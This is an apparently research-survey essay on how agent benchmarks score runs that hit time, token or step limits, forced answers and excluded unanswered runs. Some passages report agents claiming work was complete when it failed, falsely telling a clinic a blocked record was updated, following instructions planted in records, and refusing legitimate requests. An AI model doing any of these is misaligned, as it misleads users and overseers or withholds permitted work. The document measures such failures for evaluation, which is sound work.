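Their own larger experiment, in which four models answered from supplied documents without search tools, shows why the separation matters. The grader initially put abstentions and invalid responses under one label, which covered 5,048 of 26,665 responses. The researchers then split these by a fixed rule. A response counts as a failure if it never finished, reached the token limit without an answer line, or received an unreadable verdict from the grader. It counts as an abstention if the model wrote in its answer line that it couldn't answer. The rest, such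 as responses with several answers, count as "no single answer". This gave 283 failures, 4,509 abstentions and 256 responses with no single answer.

Without documents, Qwen3.5 abstained in only 2.0% of responses and failed in 11.0%, mostly because it ran out of tokens. Google's Gemma 4 abstained in 8.5% and failed in 0.3%. The combined label covered 16.4% of Qwen3.5's responses and 9.5% of Gemma 4's, which could give the false impression that Qwen3.5 abstained more often.

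Unanswered runs also lower the measured rate of other behaviors. Nemotron repeated the misleading guess in none of the 25 unaided search runs that had one in the conversation, compared with 21 of 100 runs in an earlier test with different settings. But 68% of the 25 runs had no readable answer, so only about eight could have repeated the guess. The lower rate therefore may not mean that Nemotron was better at resisting a wrong suggestion.

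### How often forced answers are right

A forced answer helps if the agent has already done most of the work and only needs to stop. *Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small reasoning models on 100 school mathematics problems, with 2,048 tokens per problem and no tools. If a model had given no valid answer by token 1,984, the software ended its reasoning and inserted the opening of a final answer for it to complete. The inserted text counted toward the limit, so the model got no extra tokens.

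| Model and method | Correct | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no forced answer | 82 | 4 | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B, forced answer | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, no forced answer | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, forced answer | 87 | 13 | 0 |

Of the 26 missing answers, 15 became correct and 11 became wrong. No previously correct answer was lost. When Chang and colleagues repeated the test with another random seed, accuracy rose by 7 and 10 points, though one problem still had no answer. Formatting could explain part of the gain, since some unfinished reasoning already contained the right number. In the first test, a program that looked for the last number in the text recovered only one extra correct answer per model. A better program might have found more, so the researchers still consider formatting a strong possible explanation.

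The results for agents are less favorable. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that could return irrelevant text. After an agent had judged five results in a row to be useless, the harness allowed it only to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was then right on 114 of 284 questions. Without this restriction, it answered only one of them at that point and kept searching on the rest. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 15–17% of the time when they answered at that point, and at most 7% of the time when they kept searching. These agents had to rely on memory because their searches had failed, so agents that have collected useful evidence may do better.

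*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) allows another estimate. Its agent, which answers questions from a network of linked data, receives a warning after using about 80% of its tool calls and must answer when they run out. With a limit of 10 calls, the agent exhausted its budget on 118 of 258 questions without a voluntary answer. Overall accuracy was still 63.6%, or about 164 correct answers. Even if all 140 voluntary answers were correct, at least 24 of the forced answers must have been correct too.

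Forcing an answer from a model that has chosen to abstain is different from asking for one when the budget runs out. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a test that prevented a model from abstaining. The model failed on 86% of the tasks where it would have abstained, compared with 58% of all tasks.

| Source of the forced answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problems near the token limit | 15/26 ≈ 58% |
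| Claude Haiku 4.5 after five useless results | 114/284 ≈ 40% |
| Data-network agent after 10 tool calls | at least 24/118 ≈ 20% |
| Models with 7–8 billion parameters after useless results | 15–17% |
| Model prevented from abstaining | 14% |

The models and tasks differ too much for a general estimate, but forced answers are clearly often wrong. Replacing an empty run with a guess cannot lower accuracy, but it may lower a score that penalizes wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains and a missing answer scores zero, only the mathematics case shows a clear gain.

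Forced answers also help explain why scores differ. *ThinkBit* (2026) compares compressed versions of a small model on mathematics problems. When the models decided when to stop, one version scored 39.0% and a rival 27.8%. With an answer forced after 16,000 tokens, they scored 41.0% and 41.4%. Comparing the two sets of scores shows that the first version's 11-point lead came from finishing more often.

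### The request becomes part of the test

Many agent designs include a request for an answer when the budget runs out. *W&D* (2026), for example, describes a research agent that receives a countdown of its remaining budget and must answer when it reaches the turn limit. The wording and timing of these messages can change the results as much as the choice of model.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a prompt that stated the limit of eight actions, showed a counter, warned that an unanswered question counts as wrong, and allowed answers from memory. Compared with the basic prompt, success rose from 19.2% to 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 26.3% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, putting Qwen slightly ahead. Allowing answers from memory had little effect on its own for these two models.

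The prompt mainly made the agents wait until their last action to answer. When the search tool kept failing, the three smallest models gave 51–79% of their answers on that action. Doubling the budget moved the answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many tool calls but didn't answer more questions correctly. Such a prompt can lower the OOF rate without improving the agent's judgment of when to stop.

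Agents may also cite a budget that isn't constraining them. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), an agent trained with reinforcement learning justified 72.9% of its submissions by citing a time or turn limit, citing the effort already spent, or calling the answer a guess. The turn limit didn't force the agent to stop, and these submissions were wrong more often than the others. A reminder might encourage this behavior, though the study didn't test one.

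The request can let the agent abstain. The prompt in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026), for example, lets the agent reply that it has no candidate answer instead of guessing from weak evidence. Some agents decline even without this option. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), an agent instructed to answer BrowseComp-Plus questions explicitly declined in 33 of its 63 failures and gave a wrong answer in the other 30. The benchmark scored all 63 as incorrect.

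If the harness always gets an answer when the budget runs out, the OOF rate falls to zero no matter how often that happens. The evaluator therefore has to record where each answer came from. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark of web search agents, records whether the agent, a recovery step or a fallback supplied the final answer, and separately whether the run reached its iteration limit.

When an agent used up its 100 steps without answering, Wang and colleagues replayed the record of the run with the opening tag of an answer already in place, so that the model could only write an answer. This produced an answer in about 93% of these runs, though not necessarily a correct one. They stored the recovered answers in a separate file and left the original results unchanged. They ran the procedure before comparing the systems because recovered answers can change the ranking. On HotpotQA, however,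 they applied it to two of the older search methods but not to their own, which limits how far the recovered results can be compared.

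## Terminal-Bench 2.1: runs cut off by time and graded on what they left

When a run hits its limit on a state-graded task, the harness can test whatever the agent has done so far, without needing a final answer. Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out from a command line, works this way. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark in *Benchmarks as Software* and measured how much its time limits affect the results.

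### How the benchmark grades a run

Each task has written instructions, an isolated software environment with the necessary files, a reference solution known to work, a set of tests, and limits on time, memory and processors. The agent runs commands and edits files until it stops or the time runs out. The harness then runs the tests on the final state of the environment and marks the run as a pass or a fail.

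The agent never submits an answer, so the definition of an out-of-function run doesn't apply directly. The closest equivalent is a run that hits the time limit and fails the tests.

Task contributors set the limits based on the resources they had used, and some limits were too tight. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 tasks of version 2.0 and released the repaired set as version 2.1. They changed the time limit on four tasks. Where a limit was the problem, they aimed for at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. That margin ensures that a correct solution can run in the time allowed, but the reference solution is a script that already contains the right commands. An agent has to find them first, which may take much longer.

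Version 2.0 counted some correct runs as wrong. One task requires a program that works in both C and Python. Changing only its tests raised the pass rate across agents from 5% to 80%.

### Timed-out runs that pass

Buchanan and colleagues removed runs with infrastructure failures, about 27% of the total, and sorted the rest into three outcomes: pass, completed but wrong, and timeout.

As in LifelongAgentBench, a stopped run can still pass. The harness marked 11.8% of the timed-out runs it graded as passes. These runs fit two of the three outcomes. The researchers call the three mutually exclusive, but they don't say which label a passing timeout gets.

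In an invented example of 100 runs, 46 finish and pass, 20 finish and fail, and 34 time out. Four of the 34 timed-out runs (11.8%) pass.

| Outcome | If a passing timeout counts as a pass | If it counts as a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 50 | 46 |
| Completed but wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Timeout | 30 | 34 |

Runs that timed out but still passed probably count as passes, since the researchers define accuracy as the average reward and a passing run has a reward of 1 however it ended. This choice matters most for agents that time out often. If 80 of 100 runs timed out and the same 11.8% of them passed, counting those passes as failures would lower the pass rate by about 9 points.

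*Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which tests ways of shortening the record an agent carries from step to step, avoids the ambiguity by stating the order in which it classifies runs. It first counts every successful run as a success, however the run ended. It then divides the rest into runs that hit the time limit, runs that hit the step limit, runs that submitted unsuccessful work, and other or missing outcomes.

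This rule keeps the success rate correct, but it hides how many runs hit a limit. In the example, a reader would see 30 timeouts and not know that four more runs timed out. Recording the verdict and the ending separately, as SPA-Bench does, would keep all four counts (46, 4, 20 and 30), and anyone could calculate either version of the table from them.

### Timeouts under different harnesses

Over half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share was 68% under Claude Code and 18% under Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent.

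The harnesses may not explain this gap. Buchanan and colleagues ran Claude Code with two Claude models and GLM 5.1, and Gemini CLI with two Gemini models, so no model ran in both. They set the Claude models to high reasoning effort and left the Gemini models at the default. More reasoning usually takes more time, so the setting alone could have caused some of the timeouts.

The time limit also includes the time the model provider takes to generate text and the machine takes to execute commands, so a slow provider can turn a pass into a timeout. A cap on agent steps doesn't depend on speed, so the share of runs that hit it is easier to reproduce than the share that time out.

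Timeouts were most common among the weakest agents. The researchers also tested most of the models in Terminus-2, a basic harness that comes with the benchmark. In that harness, most of the failures by GPT 5.4 mini, Kimi K2.6 and two smaller open models (Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B) were timeouts rather than wrong results. These figures alone don't show whether the agents were too slow or would have failed even with more time.

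### Raising the limit up to 32 times

Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limits in stages, up to 32 times the original, so a task with a 15-minute limit would get eight hours. Agents could still stop when they finished. Because of the cost, they tested only some of the agents this way.

At the longest limit, few runs still timed out, except those with the small Qwen 3.5 models. Most of the remaining failures were therefore runs that ended before the limit with the task unsolved.

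The clearest result comes from running the same model in two harnesses, Terminus-2 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Model | Codex's lead at the standard limit | Codex's lead at 32 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | about 20 points | closed |
| GPT 5.4 mini | about 30 points | about 5 points |

At the standard time limit, a 20-point lead equals about 18 of the 89 tasks, which the researchers note is comparable to the differences between models. The longer runs suggest that Codex mostly helps GPT 5.4 solve problems faster, but a developer who saw only the standard results might conclude that it helps the model solve harder ones.

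The figures for GPT 5.4 mini also give a rough minimum for how many timeouts stopped a run that would have succeeded. The gap between Codex and Terminus-2 shrank by 25 points, so if more time didn't lower Codex's accuracy, Terminus-2's rose by at least 25 points. Apart from chance differences between repeated runs, this means that at least a quarter of all Terminus-2 runs with this model failed at the standard limit but would have passed with more time.

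Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B solved many more tasks as the time limit rose, but their coverage leveled off below that of the stronger models. Coverage is the estimated probability that at least one of several attempts at a task succeeds, and it is usually higher than accuracy. GLM 5.1 reached high coverage with much less time than the others. GPT 5.4 also reached high coverage but needed more tokens to do so.

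### The timeout rate depends on the agent and the budget

Let T be the time that an agent would take to end a run by itself, and let L be the time limit. Then

timeout rate = P(T > L)

accuracy = P(T ≤ L and the finished work passes) + P(T > L and the work left at time L passes).

If the agent works the same way regardless of the time limit L, raising L can lower the timeout rate but not increase it. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the runs that now finish are right. In this invented example, two agents each make 100 runs, and every run that times out fails.

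| | Slow agent, standard limit | Slow agent, 32 times | Stuck agent, standard limit | Stuck agent, 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 65 | 40 | 44 |
| Wrong | 20 | 33 | 20 | 50 |
| Timeout | 40 | 2 | 40 | 6 |

At the standard limit, the agents have the same accuracy and the same timeout rate, so reporting both numbers doesn't distinguish them. With more time, most of the slow agent's timeouts become correct runs, while most of the stuck agent's become wrong ones. GPT 5.4 mini in Terminus-2 resembles the slow agent. The models in WorldBench are closer to the stuck agent, since raising their cap from 30 steps to 50 added at most 1.9 points.

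Agents can work differently when the limit changes. When Zhang and colleagues showed agents a counter of their remaining actions, doubling the budget mostly made the agents answer later. For such agents, raising the limit may barely change the share of runs that reach it.

The type of budget also affects how often runs are cut off. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, Satish and colleagues shortened the record for agents running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Some methods cut token use to about a third, but the runs took 20–80% longer. These agents would therefore hit a token budget less often than the original agent, but a time limit more often.

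Testing longer limits requires new runs, but an evaluator can estimate the effect of shorter ones from existing logs. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) ran coding agents with a cap of 75 steps. To estimate the score at any lower cap, they counted successful runs that had taken more steps than that cap as failures. This slightly underestimates the score, because a run stopped at the lower cap might already have produced a working fix.

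None of this shows that 32 times the limit is the right setting. A user who needs a repair within the hour has good reason to prefer the faster harness, even if both would succeed by the next day. Buchanan and colleagues call any fixed budget an arbitrary operating point. They recommend setting a minimum budget that makes each task feasible, then testing how much the results change with the budget.

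### When most failures hit the limit

Timeouts make up an even larger share of failures in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment, repairing a climate-data program or playing *Super Mario Bros*. Agents have 90 minutes per task, and the tests again run on the final state.

The tests give partial credit. They divide each task into subtasks, with a score r_k from 0 to 1 and a weight w_k for each, and the reward is the weighted average:

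R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k.

With four equally weighted subtasks and scores of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0, the reward is 0.6. Li and colleagues count a task as resolved if the reward is at least 0.95. By this standard, 17 models resolved the task in 50 of 782 runs, or 6.4%.

Most unresolved runs (79%) hit the 90-minute limit. The agent stopped by itself in another 19%, and harness errors ended 3%. The timed-out runs had mostly made limited progress, with an average reward between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model.

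The 79% figure, 518 of 660 unresolved runs, may not cover all the models, because 782 runs with 50 successes leave 732 unresolved. Leaving out Grok 4.5, which resolved 13 tasks, and either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6-sol, which each resolved seven, gives exactly 660. These three models averaged 71–75 minutes per run, while most of the others averaged over 80, so including every model would probably lower the share.

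The low rewards suggest that a few more minutes would rarely have been enough, but they don't show that the agents were stuck. If reward grew steadily with time, a run at 0.35 after 90 minutes would need a little over four hours in total, and a run at 0.10 would need 15 hours. Both are well within the 32-fold extension that changed the results on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Progress is unlikely to be that steady, and Li and colleagues didn't test longer limits, so it is unclear how many of these agents were only slow.

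The benchmark's design also makes timeouts more likely. The developers repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with a 90-minute limit and adjusted the tasks until they were hard but solvable. Some tasks also have no obvious stopping point. In the *Super Mario Bros* task, the agent has to clear as many levels as it can, so it has a reason to keep playing until time runs out.

Agents that stopped early were sometimes close to success. In 14 of the 124 runs that the agent ended itself, the reward was at least 0.75. On one legal task involving about 600 documents, seven models stopped with rewards of 0.80–0.87 and about 20 minutes left.

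### When most failures end early

In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), coding agents almost always had time left when they failed. Each of the benchmark's 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests on the same program, such as building a Lua interpreter and then upgrading it one version at a time. The paper calls each request a step, though it may take the agent many actions. The agent has two to four hours per request, with a timer showing the time left. The harness tests the program when the agent finishes or the time runs out, and the next request starts from whatever the agent left.

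Only 12% of failed requests came within five minutes of the time limit. Since 65% of requests failed, that is about 8% of the total. Timeouts probably account for less than this, because some agents may have stopped by themselves in the last five minutes.

Zeng and colleagues then had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' final messages in a sample of 2,157 requests, without showing it which requests had passed.

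| Final message | Share of failed requests |
|---|---|
| Reports the work as complete and names no problem | 52% |
| Names a failing check or missing feature | 26% |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

An agent's report that it completed the work is weak evidence that it succeeded. Requests failed 57% of the time after such a report, not much below the 65% for all requests. The failure rate after such a report was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% for Grok 4.7.

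The agents that admitted to a problem usually had time to work on it, with a median of 66 minutes left. Two of the nine models ran out of time more often, Qwen 3.8 Max in 39% of its failed requests and MiMo 2.6 Pro in 24%.

| | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | Multi-step SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 minutes per task | 2–4 hours per request |
| Failures at or near the limit | 79% | 12% |
| Main problem | Unfinished work | Faulty work that the agent considers complete |

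The longer limit in Multi-step SWE doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. For six of the nine models, the median failed request used 24–37% of its budget. With the most common limit of two hours, that is about 29–44 minutes, so these runs would also have ended well before a 90-minute limit. The benchmarks also used different models and mostly different harnesses. Another possible reason is that many Multi-step SWE requests come with public tests, and agents typically stopped once those tests or their own had passed. The hidden tests exposed errors the agents had missed. In one run, a program for laying out web pages passed every public test but handled floating elements incorrectly. Only two public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 hidden ones.

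A developer working on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench could try a faster agent or a longer limit. For Multi-step SWE, better checking looks more promising. Zeng and colleagues say they can't tell from their runs whether more time would help, because failing agents seldom used all the time they had.

### What a stopped run leaves behind

Harnesses can also recover work from runs that hit a step or cost limit. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software, stopped a run after 75 steps or $2 of model use. It then submitted any changes the agent had made to the program as the solution. Some of these submissions succeeded, for example when an agent had already fixed the bug and reached the cost limit while testing the fix.

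Recovery only helps if the agent has done something useful. The researchers trained their own model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, which solved 40.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Limits stopped 53% of its failed runs, or about 32% of all its runs, often before the agent had changed any of the program's source code. They sorted these stopped runs by what the agent had left:

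- The agent had changed no source file and run no tests, so it was probably still looking for the bug.
- The agent had run tests but changed no source file, so it was probably trying to reproduce the bug.
- The agent had changed source files, but not all of the ones that the reference solution changes.
- The agent had changed all of those files, but the program still failed the tests.

A plain count of capped runs would combine all four groups. More steps seem most likely to help an agent that has found the right files, and less likely to help one that has spent 75 steps looking for them.

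In over 25% of the model's runs, it used the same type of command at least ten times in a row, compared with under 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Runs with ten such repetitions failed 89% of the time. Warning the agent and making it choose a different command greatly reduced the repetition, but the share of solved tasks fell slightly, to 38.4%. The researchers suggest that repetition may be a symptom of a task the model can't solve, in which case breaking the loop doesn't remove the cause of the failure.

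The two models were almost equally accurate when they ended a run themselves, but the smaller model did so less often.

| | SWE-agent-LM-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Success on all tasks | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| Success when the agent ended the run itself | 60% | 63% |
| Runs that the agent ended itself, at most | 67% | 92% |

The last row is the first row divided by the second. It is a maximum because some successes came from runs that the harness had stopped. Most of the 18-point difference between the models comes from how often they finished. Like other figures for answered runs, the 60% doesn't show how well the smaller model would do on the tasks it didn't finish.

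A stopped run can even earn full marks. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a research agent on 40 tasks from AstaBench, a benchmark of scientific work. For each task, the agent had to carry out a study in language processing or machine learning and deliver a report, code and results. A language model then checked these against a list of 8 to 17 requirements, and the score was the share the agent met.

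Three of the 40 runs hit their step limit. They scored 1.0, 0.833 and 0.667, an average of 0.833. The other 37 averaged about 0.815. Three runs are too few to show that runs that hit the limit do as well as the rest, but scoring them as zero would have lowered the overall average from 0.816 to 0.753.

The run that scored 1.0 had finished its research and was doing final checks when it reached the limit at step 40. The run that scored 0.833 stopped at step 60 without using one of the required datasets or repeating its experiments. The run that scored 0.667 had 75 steps, but it kept hitting software conflicts and data-format errors and never completed five of its 15 requirements. The log records the same status for all three, "step limit reached".

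## Leaving unanswered runs out of the score

Some stopped runs end without an answer to grade. An evaluator can mark such a run as a failure or leave it out, so that the score covers only the runs that produced an answer. Leaving it out is reasonable if the evaluation's own infrastructure failed, but it inflates the score of an agent that refused the task or used up its tokens.

### Violations among answered runs

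*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tests whether office agents do harm while carrying out ordinary requests. Era by Eon is a product that simulates a company's business software, such as Slack for chat and Zendesk for customer support. A gateway records every change an agent attempts but carries none of them out. In one task, the user asks the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic that the record is updated. The gateway refuses the change, so an agent that reports success to the clinic makes a false claim.

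Violations include making false claims, sending confidential data to a customer, following instructions that someone planted in a record, and refusing a legitimate request. The violation rate is the number of runs with at least one violation divided by the number of answered runs. A run counts as unanswered if the model refused to start, its answer was badly formatted, the conversation exceeded the model's context window, or the provider's service failed.

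The researchers ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks, for a total of 2,337 runs. They excluded the 33 unanswered runs from the score, and 918 of the remaining 2,304 (40%) contained a violation. They report the number of unanswered runs beside every rate and acknowledge that excluding these runs favors a model that refuses to start a hard task.

Only 1.4% of runs were unanswered, but they were spread unevenly across models. Eight models had none, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each had six unanswered runs out of 123. The last column of the next table is calculated from the published counts.

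| Model | Violations / answered runs | Unanswered runs | Violation rate | Rate if unanswered runs count as violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26/120 | 3 | 21.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27/123 | 0 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Nova Pro | 28/122 | 1 | 23.0% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29/123 | 0 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45/117 | 6 | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50/123 | 0 | 40.7% | 40.7% |

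Claude Opus 5.5 drops from first place to a three-way tie for second, and Claude Fable 5.1 falls behind GPT-6 Sol. These gaps are too small to be reliable with three runs per task, but the order on a leaderboard would still change.

Counting the refusals as violations may be too harsh, though. In all three of its unanswered runs, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to start a task in which a user asks the agent to purge records that the company must keep. The correct behavior is to refuse the purge. If the three runs count as free of violations, the model's rate is 26/123, or 21.1%, slightly lower than the published figure. Still, a model that refuses at the start hasn't checked the retention policy, and might also refuse a deletion that the policy allows.

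Excluding unanswered runs could also hide real violations. An agent might send a customer a confidential score and then continue until the conversation exceeds the agent's context window. The gateway would have recorded the disclosure, but the run would not count toward the rate.

Dividing each count by all 123 runs avoids both problems. Claude Opus 5.5 would then have violations in 21.1% of its runs, correct work in 65.9%, neither in 10.6% and no answer in 2.4%.

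### How exclusion can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, two models are each given 70 ordinary tasks and 30 hard ones. Model P attempts all 100, while model Q refuses to start 25 of the hard tasks.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Violations on ordinary tasks | 7/70 = 10% | 10/70 ≈ 14% |
| Violations on hard tasks | 15/30 = 50% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Unanswered runs | 0 | 25 |
| Violations among all answered runs | 22/100 = 22% | 13/75 ≈ 17% |

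Model Q has more violations per answered run than model P on both kinds of task, but its overall rate is lower because hard tasks make up only 7% of its answered runs, compared with 30% of P's. Printing the 25 unanswered runs beside Q's rate lets readers see that runs are missing, but not that they all came from hard tasks. The evaluator has to publish results by task to show that.

Models can differ considerably in how often they decline to answer. In one task from *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests models that grade other models' output, two models received identical prompts, but one declined a quarter of the items and the other declined none.

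### Failed calls recorded as decisions

Keeping every failure in the score can also mislead if the software records failures as something else. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) simulates a supply chain in which four agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. In each of 12 periods, every agent calls its model once to decide how much to order or produce. Each model makes 288 decisions over six games.

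The main measure is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. It is high when small changes in demand lead to large swings in orders. Amar also counted attempts to break the rules, such as ordering more than the company could pay for.

In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 calls failed, as did 8 of GPT-6 Luna's. The software treated each failed call as an invalid order, so it recorded an order of zero and logged a rule violation.

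A single false zero can change the bullwhip ratio considerably. Suppose that a company orders 12 units in every period, so its orders have no variance. If one of the 12 calls fails and becomes a zero, the average order falls to 11 and the variance rises to

(11 × 1² + 1 × 11²) / 12 = 11.

If customer demand is spread evenly from 9 to 15 units, its variance is 4, so one failed call raises the ratio from 0 to 2.75.

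Luna's calls failed because they exceeded the account's limit of 20 requests per minute, and DeepSeek's failed because its replies exceeded the cap of 4,000 output tokens. Amar raised the cap to 12,000, made fewer calls at once, waited longer between retries and repeated the games with both models. Luna's rate-limit failures disappeared, and its only failed call returned a badly formatted reply. DeepSeek still failed seven times, each time using all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and returning no visible text. The prompts were short and ordinary, so Amar thinks a larger cap is unlikely to help.

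The software now records failed calls separately from violations. In the second round, DeepSeek had one violation. The old method, which counted failed calls as violations, would have given it eight, more than GLM 5.3 Flash, which had seven violations and no failed calls.

Amar recommends distinguishing "the agent decided X" from "the agent never decided" and reporting the second number separately. The two causes of missing decisions call for different treatment. Luna's rate-limit failures came from how the evaluator ran the test, so those games needed a rerun. A company that used DeepSeek for its ordering could also run into the hidden-reasoning problem and miss an order, so a zero is a realistic consequence of that failure, but a rule violation isn't.

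When one call in a game fails, the evaluator has to either rerun the game or discard all 48 of its decisions, because the missing order affects every later period.

Amar's reruns also showed that failed calls weren't the only source of odd results. Luna's three games with a fire at the supplier's plant had no failed calls in either round. Yet in one of those games, the factory's bullwhip ratio was 6.9 in the first round and 113.4 in the second, with the same prompts and demand. An earlier draft attributed Luna's first-round results to failed calls.

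### Who caused the failure?

These cases suggest that whether to exclude an unanswered run should depend on what stopped it. The evaluator should rerun or leave out a run stopped by the evaluator's machinery, which includes the connection to the model provider. A run should stay in the denominator if the agent's behavior stopped it. Of the four reasons for an unanswered run on Era by Eon, only a provider error clearly justifies exclusion.

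Several benchmarks have similar rules. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) repeats a run "whose outcome the test setup decided, not the agent". *OptiArena* (2026), in which models try to improve game-playing programs, allows a rerun after an evaluator crash, but not after a destructive edit or a timeout caused by the model's code.

In *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on operating computer infrastructure, the evaluators retry a run that fails during setup. Once the agent can act, they score the run whatever happens, even if the agent breaks a network connection. If the damage stops the grading program from running, the agent gets zero. Without this rule, an agent could get another attempt by breaking its environment.

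Retrying the agent's own failures inflates the score. If an agent succeeds with probability p and gets up to k attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would score 78.4% if it had three attempts at each task and needed only one success. Mislabeling even a few failures also raises the score. Suppose the agent fails 60 of 100 runs, and the evaluator wrongly treats 12 of those failures as infrastructure problems and reruns them once. About five reruns will succeed, raising accuracy from 40% to roughly 45%. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) guards against this by recording the reason for every retry and reporting its metrics both with and without retries.

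Reruns can be a large part of an evaluation. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents eight hours per task to speed up scientific programs. In an earlier version of the benchmark, eight of the agents had 768 scored runs in total. Another 215 runs ended in API failures (failed requests to the model provider), 108 in infrastructure cancellations and 18 in infrastructure errors. Other runs replaced these, and the choice of which runs counted did not depend on scores.

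Some replacement runs continued the interrupted session with a fresh eight-hour limit, so an agent could get more than eight hours in total. In a snapshot of 91 such continuations, 10 went over eight hours. A rerun needs the same total budget as the original run, or an infrastructure failure can give the agent extra time.

When a rerun isn't possible, the comparison still has to be fair. According to the research organization Epoch AI, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. Those scores aren't directly comparable with a rival's score on all 500. OptiArena drops an affected game for every model in the comparison. *Async-RBench* compares two ways of delivering tool results and uses only pairs of runs with a valid score under both.

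### Hard cases

| How the run ended | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Crash before the agent could act | Rerun |
| Provider outage | Rerun with the same budget |
| Time limit reached while waiting for the provider | Rerun, or don't count the waiting time |
| Output-token limit reached | Keep, if the limit was workable |
| Context window exceeded | Usually keep |
| Memory limit exceeded | Keep, if the limit allowed for brief spikes |
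| Stopped by the provider's safety system | Keep, and also report the score without it |

A timeout can result from a slow agent, a slow provider or both. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) excludes a run if the provider stalls for more than 90 seconds. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, can instead limit working time, which doesn't include waiting for a connection or retrying a rejected request. UK AISI recommends combining the working-time limit with a longer limit on clock time, since some work may go uncounted. An evaluator can then keep runs that exhaust their working time in the score and check the logs of those that reach only the clock limit.

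When a model hits an output-token limit, it helps to check whether other models can finish within it. GLM completed all 288 of its MANGO Arena calls under the 4,000-token cap, so the cap was workable, and DeepSeek's 22 failures belong in its results for that cap. If no model could fit an answer within the limit, the evaluator would need to raise it and rerun every model that had hit it.

The agent usually contributes to a context overflow through what it reads and how much it writes. Excluding runs that overflow can badly distort a ranking. On BrowseComp-Plus, it moved Tongyi DeepResearch from fifth place to first. The evaluator would be at fault if the harness returned a tool result too large to fit in the model's context window, but the gateway on Era by Eon makes this unlikely by cutting every result to 32,000 characters.

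Crashes from running out of memory are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues count them as the agent's failure. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a 2026 article, describes a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some agents begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which can exhaust the memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. A crash on this task is therefore partly a result of the agent's approach.

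A brief spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic therefore recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher threshold at which the system stops the run.

It can be hard to decide whether to leave safety stops out of the score. In Accelerate Bench, the provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs for cybersecurity or biology content. The tasks involved a graph algorithm, an astronomy program and a plasma simulation, so the stops look like false alarms. Liu and colleagues counted them as failures, for a score of 59.4%, and also reported 65.6% for the other 29 tasks. The lower figure describes the product better because a customer would face the same stops, but the higher one better measures how well the model speeds up programs when it isn't stopped.

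### Whether the excluded runs are like the rest

Suppose that 50 of 100 runs succeed and 6 crash. Leaving out the crashes gives an accuracy of 50/94, or 53.2%. That is the same as assuming that 53.2% of the crashed runs would have succeeded.

Anthropic has evidence that leaving unanswered runs out of the score can be too generous. Its engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings. The strictest setting killed a run as soon as it exceeded the task's specified resources, and the loosest had no cap.

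| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.8% | — |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

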